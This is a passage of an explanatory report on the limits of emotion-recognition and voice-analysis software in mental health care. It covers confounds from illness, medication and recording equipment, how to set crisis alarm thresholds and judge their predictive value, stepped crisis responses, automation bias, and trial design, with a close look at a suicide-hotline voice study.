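Software can mistake the reduced facial movement of Parkinson's disease for sadness. In *Changes in facial expressions can distinguish Parkinson's disease via Bayesian inference*, Mouse, Gong and colleagues (2025) filmed 18 patients and 18 healthy people reading words aloud and scored the recordings with FaceReader. For one-syllable words, the median sadness score was 0.25 for patients and 0.11 for healthy people. Reading a list of words gives people little reason to feel sad, and the study excluded anyone with previous psychiatric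 problems. The software may have scored patients as sadder because a face that rarely smiles, with mouth corners that barely lift, resembles the sad faces in its training data.

The patients were also older (12 of the 18 were 70 or over, compared with 5 of the healthy group), so age may explain part of the difference. The researchers treated tens of thousands of video frames as separate observations in their significance tests, which makes a result from 36 people look far more certain than it is. They did not ask participants how they felt.

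Dementia can interfere with emotion recognition before the software estimates any emotion, when it locates landmarks on the face. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* reports a study that compared software with human experts in marking these landmarks on older people's faces. The software was significantly less accurate for people with dementia than for those living independently. If it puts the corner of the mouth in the wrong place, its estimate of the emotion can be wrong even if the person's expression is clear.

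Medication is another possible cause. Antipsychotics block dopamine receptors, and strong blocking can slow movement, including the movements of speech. In *Language disturbances in schizophrenia*, de Boer, Voppel and colleagues (2020) compared interviews from three groups: people taking stronger blockers, people taking weaker ones and healthy volunteers.

| | Stronger blockers (23 people) | Weaker blockers (18) | Healthy (40) |
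|---|---|---|---|
| Syllables per second | 5.5 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Average pause, in seconds | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Total words | 1,043 | 1,486 | 1,769 |

Symptoms were about equally severe in the two patient groups, which makes the drugs a plausible cause. But doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, and of the three measures in the table, only the number of words differed significantly between the patient groups. *Acoustic speech markers for schizophrenia-spectrum disorders* found no overall effect of drug type or dose on 88 measurements of the voice. Medication may have a greater effect on how much and how fast people talk than on the sound of their voices.

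Antipsychotics may also change the feelings themselves. In *Psychological side effects of antipsychotic medication after remission from first-episode psychosis*, people on higher doses reported flatter emotions during the day, especially pleasant ones. If a patient's scores flatten after a dose increase, the patient may be calmer, feeling less of everything, or just as upset but slower to show it. The software can't distinguish between these, so a therapist would have to ask the patient.

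### Face and voice in borderline personality disorder

People with borderline personality disorder often have intense, rapidly changing emotions and a fear of abandonment. Villanueva-Valle, Díaz and colleagues recorded clinical interviews with five women who had the disorder and five who did not (*Facial and Vocal Expressions During Clinical Interviews Suggest an Emotional Modulation Paradox*, 2021). They analyzed the faces with FaceReader and the voices with a program that measures pitch and loudness.

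The patients' faces showed less sadness, with an average score of 0.051 compared with 0.13 for the other women. The two groups' voices did not differ significantly in pitch or loudness. Angry and disgusted expressions tended to accompany a higher or louder voice in the patients but not in the other women. Because the patients' faces and voices were more closely linked for these emotions, the results don't simply show that their voices revealed feelings that their faces hid.

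If that pattern held more widely, a score that combined face and voice would vary more in these patients, because both would rise together. The evidence is too weak to base a system's design on. The researchers argue that about 17,000 measurements per person make up for the small sample, but more video of the same five women reveals little about other patients. Four of the five were taking medication. All had a history of trauma, and the researchers suggest that they may have felt threatened by the male interviewer. Nobody asked the women what they were feeling, so the study can't show whether they hid sadness or felt less of it.

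### Phone lines, cameras and being watched

The same patient's scores can change with the equipment. A traditional phone line samples sound 8,000 times a second, which removes all frequencies above 4,000 Hz, including some of the evidence of arousal, and compression then removes more of the sound.

*Q-BWE* (2026) tested a model that restores missing high frequencies to speech. When trained on clean recordings, the model performed fairly well on G.711, a standard common on landlines, but much worse on AMR-NB, an older mobile standard. Training on phone-quality speech improved some measures but did not solve the problem. The test did not involve emotion, but a voice-emotion model trained on studio recordings would face the same change in audio quality when used on phone calls.

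Calls also lose short stretches of sound, typically 20 milliseconds at a time. A phone may fill the gap with silence or with a repeat of the previous stretch. For a voice vibrating 200 times per second, each gap covers four vibrations, so either method can distort jitter and shimmer.

Newer compression methods use neural networks and can shrink speech much further. *AffectCodec* (2026) reports that existing neural methods systematically lose emotional information, and that its own design brought the largest improvements at 3 kilobits per second or less. The researchers measured the loss with other emotion models instead of human listeners, which is the relevant comparison for a clinic because its software would also analyse the compressed call.

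Background noise can hide quiet speech, fill in pauses and make people talk louder. To measure its effect on models trained on clean audio, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested them on podcast clips mixed with city sounds at the same volume as the speech. A clinic could run the same test with recordings of its own corridor or ventilation.

There is little direct evidence on how video compression affects emotion scores. Heavy compression removes fine detail, including the skin folds that reveal small movements, and a dropped frame can hide a brief expression. A laptop on a low table or a camera high on a ward wall films the face at an angle, which causes much the same problems as a turned head.

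People also behave differently on video. *VIP-MINGLE* (2026) compared group conversations in person and by videoconference. Software detected more happiness, surprise and fear in person, and more disgust and neutral expression on video. The cameras may explain some of this, but human annotators also found the video conversations less eventful, with fewer interruptions and gaps. *How Video Meetings Change Your Expression* (2024) showed that even a simple classifier could distinguish people's faces on video calls from their faces in person. A patient who switches from clinic visits to video calls might therefore seem flatter without feeling any different.

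People may also hold back when they know software is monitoring them, as some volunteers did in the webcam research on emotion. By contrast, the home-care patients in Spens and colleagues' study said they were comfortable with audio recording, and 54 of 55 also had a clinician's visit recorded. But these patients had agreed to take part, and their clinicians weren't shown a live emotion score. Patients who expect their distress to trigger an alarm have more reason to hide it.

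### What a subgroup test should report

A useful subgroup test reports, for each group, how many people took part, how many were distressed, and how many distressed people and how many calm people the software flagged at the alarm threshold the clinic will use. Readers can then calculate sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value. A single "bias score" can't show whether the software misses distressed patients or raises false alarms about calm ones.

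The counts also show how uncertain a result is. In the invented example, the system flagged 8 of 20 distressed patients in group B, a sensitivity of 40% with a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 61%. If it had flagged 80 of 200, the interval would run from about 33% to 47%. A developer who tests only a few people from a group and finds no significant difference has not shown that the system works equally well for them.

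The results should include recordings that the software couldn't score. Suppose it had failed to find the faces of 10 of the 20 distressed patients in group B, and the developer had left those patients out. The same 8 alarms would then give a sensitivity of 8 out of 10, or 80%, although the system would have missed 12 of the 20.

Testers should report accuracy separately by diagnosis, medication and recording equipment, as well as by race, sex and age. Combinations also matter, because a system might work for older people in general and for phone calls in general but not for older people on the phone. No test can cover every combination, so a clinic should start with those most common among its own patients. Testers should also report who supplied the reference labels, because if raters misjudge a group, their labels can hide the software's errors about that group.

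Even within a group, a system can perform well on average but fail for some individuals. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues propose calculating performance separately for each speaker, which would show whether a few people account for most of the errors. The speakers also need to be absent from the training data, as in Baah-Mensah and Owusu's stricter test. Otherwise, a system could look fair across groups only because it had memorized people from all of them.

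### Comparing patients with themselves

One possible remedy is to compare each patient with their own earlier recordings, most simply by subtracting their usual score from each new one. In Mouse and colleagues' study, the typical sadness score for reading words aloud was 0.25 for Parkinson's patients and 0.11 for healthy people. An alarm set at 0.20 would therefore have gone off for a typical patient but not for a typical healthy person. Subtracting each person's usual score would put both at zero.

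Subtraction doesn't help if the patient's expressions are also smaller than other people's. For that, software can divide by the patient's usual variation:

adjusted score = (current score − usual score) / usual standard deviation

Suppose one patient's distress score has a standard deviation of 0.02 and another's has a standard deviation of 0.10. A rise of 0.04 is two standard deviations for the first patient and less than half of one for the second, so only the first patient's rise would stand out. But measuring changes against each patient's usual variation magnifies errors just as much. If a change in lighting, such as opening the blinds, can move the score by 0.04, the software might raise a false alarm about the first patient each time it happens.

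The baseline also has to come from a situation like the one being assessed. In *Emotional mimicry and smiling behaviors in schizophrenia*, people with schizophrenia had much the same facial activity as others during a baseline recording but smiled significantly less in conversation. A one-minute recording of them sitting quietly would not have shown the difference. Baselines can also go out of date when a patient changes medication or moves from clinic visits to phone calls.

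A more serious problem is that patients usually come to a clinic because they are already unwell. If a patient is severely distressed throughout the first few sessions, the software will treat that distress as normal and report "no change" when it continues. Showing the original score beside the adjusted one would reduce this risk, though the original may be the misleading one for a patient with Parkinson's disease.

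In the webcam research, people's expressions closely matched their own feelings, which gives some reason to expect personal baselines to help. FaceReader's correction for a neutral face barely improved its accuracy on young adults, but patients with unusual resting faces have more to gain. A benefit is also possible in schizophrenia. Ivančík and colleagues found no link between face and feeling there, but they compared patients with one another, and one person's face might still change with their feelings from day to day.

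Researchers could test whether adjusting for each patient's baseline improves accuracy by recording patients over several sessions. They would set the baseline from the early sessions, then compare adjusted and unadjusted scores with patients' own ratings in the later ones. They would need to fix the baseline before looking at the later sessions, because a live system can use only earlier recordings.

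## Turning a distress score into an alarm and a crisis response

An alarm needs a threshold, the score at which the software interrupts the therapist. On a five-point distress scale, a clinic might choose 4. A lower threshold catches more crises but causes more false alarms. In the invented example below, a clinic holds 1,000 sessions, and in 20 of them the patient is in crisis, meaning acute danger such as intending to attempt suicide that night.

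| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Crises flagged | Crises missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 95% | 12 | 8 | 49 |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 16 | 4 | 98 |
| Low | 95% | 70% | 19 | 1 | 294 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches four more crises and adds 49 false alarms, about 12 for each additional crisis caught. Lowering it from middle to low catches three more crises and adds 196 false alarms, about 65 for each.

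Whether that is a good exchange depends on what staff do when the alarm goes off. Let *p* be the probability that the patient is in crisis, *B* the benefit of responding if they are, and *H* the harm of responding if they aren't. On average, responding does more good than harm when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

A clinic needs more evidence for a police visit than for a tactful question. For a question, *B* might be 49 times *H*, so the therapist should ask whenever the probability is above 2%. For a police visit, *B* might be only four times *H*, so the probability would have to be above 20%.

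A developer would have to find out how often patients with each distress score turn out to be in crisis, because the score isn't a probability. Some risk models estimate the probability directly. The best model in *Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents* flagged anyone whose estimated probability was at least 16%, and 27% of those it flagged were real cases.

Other services set the threshold by how many people they can help. REACH VET, a US program for military veterans that does not use emotion recognition, flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest estimated suicide risk each month. In 2021, that was about 6,800 people a month, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. This keeps the workload manageable, but *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* found that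 most patients who died by suicide were in the lower-risk group.

### Why most alarms are false

With the middle threshold, the software raises 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only 16 of 114 alarms, or 14%, are real. This share is the positive predictive value. For any number of sessions *N*, the true alarms number *N* × base rate × sensitivity, and the false alarms number *N* × (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity). Dividing the true alarms by all alarms cancels *N*:

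positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

Here the share of alarms that are real crises is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098), or 0.14. The detector is better than most emotion software that researchers have tested, but most of its alarms are false because there are 49 calm sessions for every crisis. Even a small error rate among the calm sessions produces more alarms than the crises do.

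The same calculation can be done in odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of a crisis by the positive likelihood ratio, sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which here is 0.8 / 0.1, or 8. The odds therefore rise from 1:49 to 8:49. Spittal and colleagues used this method to show how an algorithm with a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the best average in their review, would perform in different populations. For suicide within a year in the general population (base rate 0.01%), 0.1% of its alarms would be correct. For suicide among people discharged after hospital treatment for self-harm (base rate 2%), 17% would be correct. For repeated self-harm in that group (base rate 16%), 66% would be correct.

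Those base rates cover a whole year, while a live alarm concerns the next few hours or days. If a 2% yearly risk were spread evenly, the risk in any one week would be about 0.04%, and only 0.4% of the algorithm's alarms would be followed by a suicide that week. Risk isn't spread evenly, but a clinic should still check what period a published figure covers. The 2% in the worked example is plausible only if "crisis" includes patients in acute danger who would not go on to harm themselves.

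Alarms can also look far more reliable in a study that includes an unrealistically high proportion of cases. In Spittal and colleagues' review, two algorithms both had a specificity of about 92%. The first had a positive predictive value of 90% in a study where 47% of the children were cases, while the second had a value of 4% among outpatients, of whom 0.7% were cases. If only 0.7% of the children had been cases, about 7% of the first algorithm's alarms would have been real.

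### Checking every ten seconds

The calculation so far assumes one decision per session, but a live system that scores ten-second windows makes 300 decisions in a fifty-minute session. If each window has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the windows are independent, about 26% of calm sessions (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) will have at least one false alarm, or about 254 of the 980. To keep the figure at 98, as in the example, the false-alarm rate per window would have to be about 0.035%, or 1 in 2,850.

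Errors tend to cluster in consecutive windows. A badly placed lamp affects every window until someone moves it, and smoothing makes each displayed score depend on earlier ones. Clustered errors affect fewer sessions, but they last longer and are harder to filter out. The usual filter is a persistence rule, which raises an alarm only after several high scores in a row. The table shows the share of calm sessions with a false alarm under different assumptions, with 0.1% of windows wrong in every case.

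| How errors cluster | Alarm after one high window | Alarm after three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Windows are independent | 26% | Almost none |
| Half of false windows are followed by another | 14% | 4% |
| Each error lasts ten windows | 3% | 3% |

A persistence rule prevents false alarms from coughs and other brief glitches, but not from the lamp. Waiting for three windows also delays the alarm by at least 20 seconds, and a patient who sobs once and recovers never triggers it. A developer who quotes an error rate per window should therefore also report false alarms per session, measured on complete sessions from real patients.

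A patient's chance of having a false alarm also grows over a course of treatment. With a 10% false-alarm rate per session, 72% of patients who were never in crisis would have at least one false alarm in 12 sessions, if errors were independent between sessions. If the errors come from a patient's accent or resting face, fewer patients would be affected, but those patients might have a false alarm in almost every session.

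Repeated checks are more useful when they draw on new information. In *Dynamic prediction of inpatient self-harm and suicide attempts using machine learning*, Kyron, McCullough and colleagues (2025) used daily self-reports from 17,508 psychiatric inpatients to predict self-harm over the next seven days. Models that used only information from admission raised more false alarms as the stay went on, while the accuracy of the model that received the daily reports stayed about the same.

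### A stepped crisis plan

Because most alarms are false, the first response should take little effort and be easy to reverse, and staff should escalate only when they learn something that makes danger more likely. The table gives one workable plan for a remote therapy session. Its times are suggestions, not published standards. A therapist who sees immediate danger should go straight to the last step.

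| Step | Who decides | How fast | If the signal drops or nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private prompt | The therapist decides whether to act on it | Within a minute | The display shows "no score", and the therapist continues without it. If the therapist doesn't acknowledge an alarm, a duty clinician contacts them |
| Direct question | The therapist | At the next natural pause, within about five minutes | The therapist phones the patient at once, then tries the agreed emergency contact |
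| Structured risk assessment | The therapist, with a senior colleague if unsure | Before the session ends | They decide on what they already know, while someone keeps calling |
| Safety plan | The patient and therapist together | The same session, or later that day | The therapist calls again that day and tells the duty clinician |
| Emergency help | The therapist, or the duty clinician if the therapist is unavailable | Immediately | The clinician gives the emergency services the patient's confirmed location |

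The therapist has to confirm the patient's location, phone number and emergency contact at the start of every remote session, because a patient who disconnects in distress can't supply them. The patient should also agree to the crisis response plan in advance, since consent is hardest to obtain during a crisis.

A missing score needs its own rule. The display shouldn't keep showing the last score, but experience with an app called Cogito Companion suggests that treating every lost signal as an emergency would be excessive. The app collected voice recordings and data on phone use from 83 veterans, and clinicians watched the resulting scores on a dashboard. Betthauser, Stearns-Yoder and colleagues (2020), in *Mobile App for Mental Health Monitoring and Clinical Outreach in Veterans*, report that clinicians contacted 35 of the veterans, 15 of them because scores were missing. Those 15 needed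 help with things like passwords and phone settings. Of the other 20 they contacted, nine said they felt "fine" or "great", and five had changed how they used their phones because of physical problems such as colds or recovery from surgery. The clinicians did not use the voice score to decide whom to call, so the study can't show how well a voice alarm would work.

An alert to clinicians has to be noticeable. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in neurology clinics. A model used health records to estimate each patient's risk of a suicide attempt at check-in, and when the estimate was 2% or more, the clinician saw either a pop-up or only a small icon. Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of 289 visits with the pop-up and 4% of 307 with only the icon. They recorded an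 assessment in only 22% of the pop-up visits.

If therapists also followed 42% of prompts, for true and false alarms alike, they would ask about only 7 of the 20 crises in the earlier calculation, although the software had flagged 16. Therapists might follow more prompts than neurologists, for whom suicide is not the main subject of the visit.

The direct question should be plain, such as "Are you having thoughts of killing yourself?" If the patient says yes, or the therapist is still worried, a structured assessment covers how frequent and controllable the thoughts are, whether there is a plan, and whether the patient has attempted suicide. A "no" makes danger less likely but doesn't rule it out, since most people who die by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts at an earlier assessment.

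*Suicide risk and REDCap* (Brenner, Sullan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a comparable process ran in two trials, with survey answers rather than emotion recognition triggering the alerts. A licensed clinician reviewed the alerts and tried up to three times to reach the participant by phone.

| | Sailors | Veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 279 | 69 |
| Survey alerts | 55 | 200 |
| Attempts to contact someone | 55 | 125 |
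| Participant reached | 38 | 89 |
| Highest risk level found | "Increased" in 18, "imminent" in none | "High" in 1, "intermediate" in 5 |

Clinicians never reached the participant in about 30% of cases, and they monitored answers only on business days. Business-day monitoring may be acceptable for a weekly survey, but a live alarm on a Friday evening needs someone on duty. *Measuring Mental Health in 2 Brazilian University Centers* describes a rule that staff call once a day for three days if a participant doesn't answer, which is also too slow for a live alarm. Clinicians were faster in the app trial that *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* describes. They reached participants within hours after all but one of 12 survey alerts, and judged everyone they reached to be at low risk.

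Some developers want software to respond to the patient directly. *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* (Popa, 2026) describes an assistant that infers distress from heart rate, tone of voice and text, then offers support before the user asks. The study had 24 participants. Such a system would make the first response without a clinician's judgment, which is risky because commercial voice systems have closed a call from a crying person as routine.

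No published addiction treatment program that rewards abstinence appears to have used emotion recognition. *Automated Reinforcement Management System* describes an alcohol treatment app that photographs patients as they blow into a breathalyzer, but only to check their identity.

### What a safety plan can achieve

A safety plan is a short written list, in the patient's own words, for use when suicidal thoughts return or get worse. *The experiences of consumers, clinicians and support persons* lists its usual six parts: warning signs, ways of coping alone, people who can provide distraction, family or friends who can help, professional services, and steps to limit access to lethal means. A safety plan differs from a "no-suicide contract", in which the patient promises not to attempt suicide. *Safety Planning* notes that there is no evidence such contracts work, and that patients may hide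 suicidal thoughts because they fear disappointing a clinician by breaking the contract.

The best-known study of safety planning followed 1,640 emergency department patients, most of them veterans, for six months. According to HCPLive's *Safety planning intervention linked to reduced suicidal behavior improved treatment engagement*, 3.03% of patients who received a plan and follow-up calls showed suicidal behavior, compared with 5.29% of those who received usual care. If the plan and calls caused the whole difference, they prevented suicidal behavior in one of every 44 patients. The study was quasi-experimental, so differences between the hospitals or their patients may explain part of the result. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* describes this design correctly, but *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* calls the study a randomized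 trial.

Other evidence in adults is consistent with this. *Safety Planning for Youth* cites a pooled relative risk of 0.57 for suicidal behavior (confidence interval 0.41 to 0.80) and a trial that randomized eight emergency departments and found that more screening and safety planning reduced suicides and suicide-related visits by 43%.

The results for younger patients are less encouraging. Albaum, Irwin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*, pooled five studies of safety planning on its own and found no reduction in suicidal thoughts, attempts or return visits. A clinic shouldn't assume that the adult results apply to young people, although the studies had a moderate to high risk of bias and don't show that plans are useless for them.

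*Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* concludes that safety plans appear to work better with follow-up phone calls and coordinated referrals than alone. A referral by itself often fails, since only 35% of patients attend an appointment within a week of leaving hospital, according to *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt*. Follow-up takes staff time. In *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*, clinicians aimed to make four calls to each person over six months, and could make up to eight.

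None of these studies used an emotion alarm to choose the patients, so they support having a good crisis plan with or without software. An alarm adds a benefit only if it leads staff to patients they would otherwise have missed.

### Ignored alarms and trusted silence

Staff who hear too many useless alarms stop responding to them, a problem researchers call alarm fatigue. Most of the evidence comes from intensive care. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites about 820 alarms per patient per day, more than 80% of which required no action. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* reviews a study in which 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described a colleague who didn't notice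 a patient's sudden drop in blood pressure because someone had silenced the alarm.

A therapist with 20 sessions a week would hear far fewer alarms. Based on the figures from the worked example, there would be about two a week, and about one every three weeks would be real. So few alarms are unlikely to overwhelm anyone, but a therapist who has asked six patients about suicide because of false alarms may not take the seventh alarm seriously. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* lists personalized settings and fewer unnecessary alarms among the remedies. For emotion recognition, personalized settings would bring back the problem of patients who were already distressed when the software learned their baseline.

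Staff can also trust software too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting contradictory information, and says its strength depends on the task, the interface and who is accountable. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the software gave no prompt. For a crisis alarm, the second error is more dangerous, because staff can take the absence of an alert as a reason not to ask patients about their distress.

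Wrong AI advice can mislead even trained and experienced clinicians. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI diagnosed written cases. Those who could consult error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those whose advice was wrong in half the cases scored 73.3%. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. Clinicians wouldn't put much trust in an emotion alarm that was wrong six times in seven, but they might come to trust its silence, which would be right more than 99% of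 the time.

Clinicians don't always defer to AI. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that a group made up mostly of nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, but contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists who relied mainly on their own judgment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that clinicians in some studies relied too much on the software, while those in others dismissed its alerts or lost trust in it after seeing it make mistakes. A clinic should therefore measure what its staff do when the software raises an alarm and when it doesn't.

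### False alarms and false reassurance

The harm of a false alarm depends mostly on how drastic the response is. A therapist who checks in with a calm patient loses a minute and perhaps some rapport. A patient who learns that a system misclassified their tired face as suicidal may start to guard their expression, which would make later scores less accurate. One of the veterans who tried Cogito Companion noticed that users could manipulate the mood score by sounding cheerful. In the most serious cases, a false alarm could lead to an unwanted hospital admission or a police visit.

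Software can make police contact more likely for some patients than for others. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people written summaries of calls about men in mental health crises. Participants chose between medical help and the police, and were told to choose the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. Without AI advice, they showed no significant racial or religious bias. When a deliberately biased model advised them, clinicians' odds of choosing the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention.

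The bias disappeared when the same model only flagged a risk of violence and did not recommend an action. The experiment used invented cases that stated race and religion openly, so real decisions may differ. It still suggests that an alert should describe what the software detected, such as "voice more strained than usual for three minutes", and leave the decision to the clinician. Together with the pop-up trial, it supports interrupting the therapist with such an alert.

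False reassurance is harder to notice because nothing happens on the screen. In the worked example, the software raises no alarm in 886 sessions, and four of them involve a crisis. The absence of an alarm is therefore correct 99.5% of the time, but 98% of all sessions involve no crisis anyway. The risk of a crisis is 2% across all sessions and 0.45% in those without an alarm. This difference is useful information, but it is no reason to skip a question that the therapist would otherwise ask.

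Whether therapists keep watching for signs of crisis when no alarm sounds can matter more than the software's accuracy. Suppose that therapists working alone would recognize 12 of the 20 crises, and that the software flags 80% of all crises, including 80% of those therapists would overlook. If therapists keep using their own judgment and also follow up every alarm, they would catch about 18. If they stop looking for signs themselves and respond to only 42% of alarms, they would catch about 7, fewer than they would without the software.

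For these reasons, an alarm may add a question but should never cancel one, and no score should send the police or start an admission by itself. With those limits, a clinic can reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid one missed crisis, because each false alarm leads only to a private prompt and a question. Without those limits, a positive predictive value of 14% is far too low.

### What trial would show benefit

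The closest thing to a trial of a voice-based alarm tested Cogito Companion on 279 sailors, the same group as in Brenner and colleagues' table. *Facilitating assessment of symptoms and behaviors using a smartphone application* (2026) reports that clinicians contacted sailors with the app sooner than the comparison group. But survey answers could trigger a call in both groups, while concerning app data could also trigger one in the app group. An extra trigger would tend to speed up contact even if it went off at random. The trial also had significant practical problems, and the researchers suggest that repeated questionnaires may be more feasible for now.

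Faster contact, more questions and more safety plans are steps toward a benefit, but they don't guarantee one. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* notes that the only evaluation of REACH VET found more completed appointments and more new safety plans, but no reduction in suicide deaths. Walsh and colleagues' trial was too small to detect an effect on suicide attempts, and no attempts occurred in either group within 30 days.

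A convincing trial would start with a silent phase, in which the software scores live sessions but shows nobody the results. Therapists would assess every patient's risk as usual, and researchers would compare these assessments with the alarms the software would have raised. They could then calculate the sensitivity, positive predictive value and number of false alarms per session before any patient was exposed to a false alarm.

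Researchers would then randomize clinics rather than patients, since a therapist who had used the alarm with some patients might behave differently with the rest. All clinics would use the same crisis plan and ask every patient a standard question about suicide, and half would also have the alarm. The standard question is the right comparison because it takes little time and doesn't require a camera. If it takes a minute, asking it in all 1,000 sessions would take therapists about 17 hours in total. Spittal and colleagues likewise recommend assessing the needs of everyone treated in hospital for self-harm instead of selecting patients by predicted risk. A third group of clinics could receive alarms at random moments, to control for the effect of the prompt itself.

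The main outcome should be suicidal behavior over at least six months. The trial should also count police contacts, involuntary admissions, patients who leave treatment, and crises that occurred after the software stayed silent. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each of two groups is roughly

7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

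where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of patients with the outcome in each group. If the alarm cut suicidal behavior from 5.29% to 3.03%, as in the safety-planning study, about 1,200 patients per group would be enough. An alarm added to a good crisis plan would probably do less. A reduction of a quarter would require about 4,000 patients per group, and randomizing clinics instead of patients would raise the number further. To detect a reduction of a quarter in deaths among people recently discharged from psychiatric hospital, of whom about 0.5% die by suicide within a year, researchers would need about 44,000 per group.

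## Judging a caller's risk on crisis telephone lines

A crisis counsellor usually has only one call in which to judge a caller's risk, whereas a therapist who misses a warning sign may see the patient again the next week. The counsellor must rely on the caller's words, tone, pace and silences. This makes helplines the main test of voice analysis in clinical care, because callers are in real distress and a second opinion could change what happens within minutes.

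Crisis calls are also hard for software to analyse because phone recordings lose high-frequency sound, callers may cry or talk over the counsellor, and there is usually no earlier recording of the same person for comparison.

### A test of sound alone

Su and colleagues started with 525 recorded hotline calls in which the caller talked about suicide. Two raters listened to each call, judged the risk and marked the passages about suicide. The researchers kept 164 calls, 102 low-risk and 62 high-risk. They cut 273 clips by hand from the marked passages and removed the counsellor's voice. The clips averaged about six seconds.

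The low-risk callers also had suicidal thoughts, but no plan, so the software had to distinguish levels of risk among suicidal people. This is harder than telling suicidal callers from everyone else, but closer to what a counsellor needs to know.

The researchers described each clip in two ways. The first used 50 basic features, such as pitch, loudness and jitter, averaged over the clip. For the second, they took 6,373 measurements, many of which describe how the sound changes within the clip, and kept the 50 most closely related to the risk label. They trained four kinds of classifier on about 80% of the data and tested them on the rest, never splitting clips from the same call between the training and test data. The table shows the most accurate classifier for each set of features.

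| Features | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 basic features | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 50 chosen from 6,373 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The software did no better than guessing when it used the basic features. Su and colleagues suggest that the poor sound quality of phone calls degraded these features, which earlier researchers had used on laboratory interviews. They link two of the three most influential features in the better model to valence and the third to vocal strain. A counsellor could not check any of the three by ear. The most influential one, for example, measures how unevenly the energy in one frequency band rises.

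The 0.75 is uncertain because it seems to come from a small test set. Su and colleagues don't give the size of the set, but their figures fit about 57 clips, 21 of them high-risk. If so, the best model would have caught 16 high-risk clips, missed 5 and wrongly flagged 9 low-risk ones. Calling every clip low-risk would have been right 63% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 21 runs from about 55% to 89%, and the true uncertainty is larger because those 21 clips probably came from only a dozen or so callers.

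The researchers also don't say whether they chose the 50 best features using only the training clips. Some of the 6,373 features will match the labels in 273 clips by chance. If the test clips influenced the choice, some of those chance matches would have raised the test score.

### Clear cases and hand-picked clips

Su and colleagues excluded more than two-thirds of their initial calls. They removed calls in which the counsellor had not followed up properly after the caller mentioned suicidal thoughts, calls in which the caller was too unclear for anyone to rate the risk, and calls on which the two raters disagreed. This gave the researchers cleaner labels, but a working hotline must also take calls from unclear callers, and those are the ones for whom a counsellor would most want help. If the model were right on 75% of the included calls and did no better than chance (50%) on the excluded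 ones, its overall accuracy would be about 58%.

Choosing the clips by hand also made the task easier, because a live system would have to find the relevant six seconds in a long call. By the time it did, the counsellor would have heard the caller talk about suicide and could ask directly about a plan.

The callers in the high-risk and low-risk clips also differed in age and sex. Callers aged 12 to 18 supplied 43% of the high-risk clips and 26% of the low-risk ones, and male callers supplied 47% and 34%. A program that labeled teenagers high-risk and everyone else low-risk would have been right on 59% of the clips without detecting anything about suicide. Age and sex probably don't explain the whole result, since pitch reveals a good deal about both and the models that used pitch did poorly. But Su and colleagues had too few callers to test each group separately, so it is unknown how much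 of the 0.75 comes from age and sex.

Mixing men's and women's voices in training data could also hide real signs of risk. *Acoustic and Machine Learning Methods for Speech-Based Suicide Risk Assessment* (Marie, Machart and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Gerczuk and colleagues in which men at risk of suicide sounded more agitated than other men, while women at risk sounded flatter than other women. That study had only 20 participants, but if the pattern holds, the two signs would partly cancel out in a model trained on both sexes.

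### Thirty-three studies of suicide risk and the voice

Marie and colleagues reviewed 33 studies, only three of which involved helpline callers. The median study had 67 participants. They conclude that voices differ consistently between people who are and aren't at risk, but the direction of the difference varies among the studies they reviewed. Saavedra and colleagues found lower pitch in people at risk during a reading task, while Figueroa and colleagues found higher pitch in the vowel sounds of adolescents at risk. The two studies also found opposite differences in jitter. Both results may be correct, since the participants and speaking tasks differed, but a hotline could not turn them into one rule for its callers.

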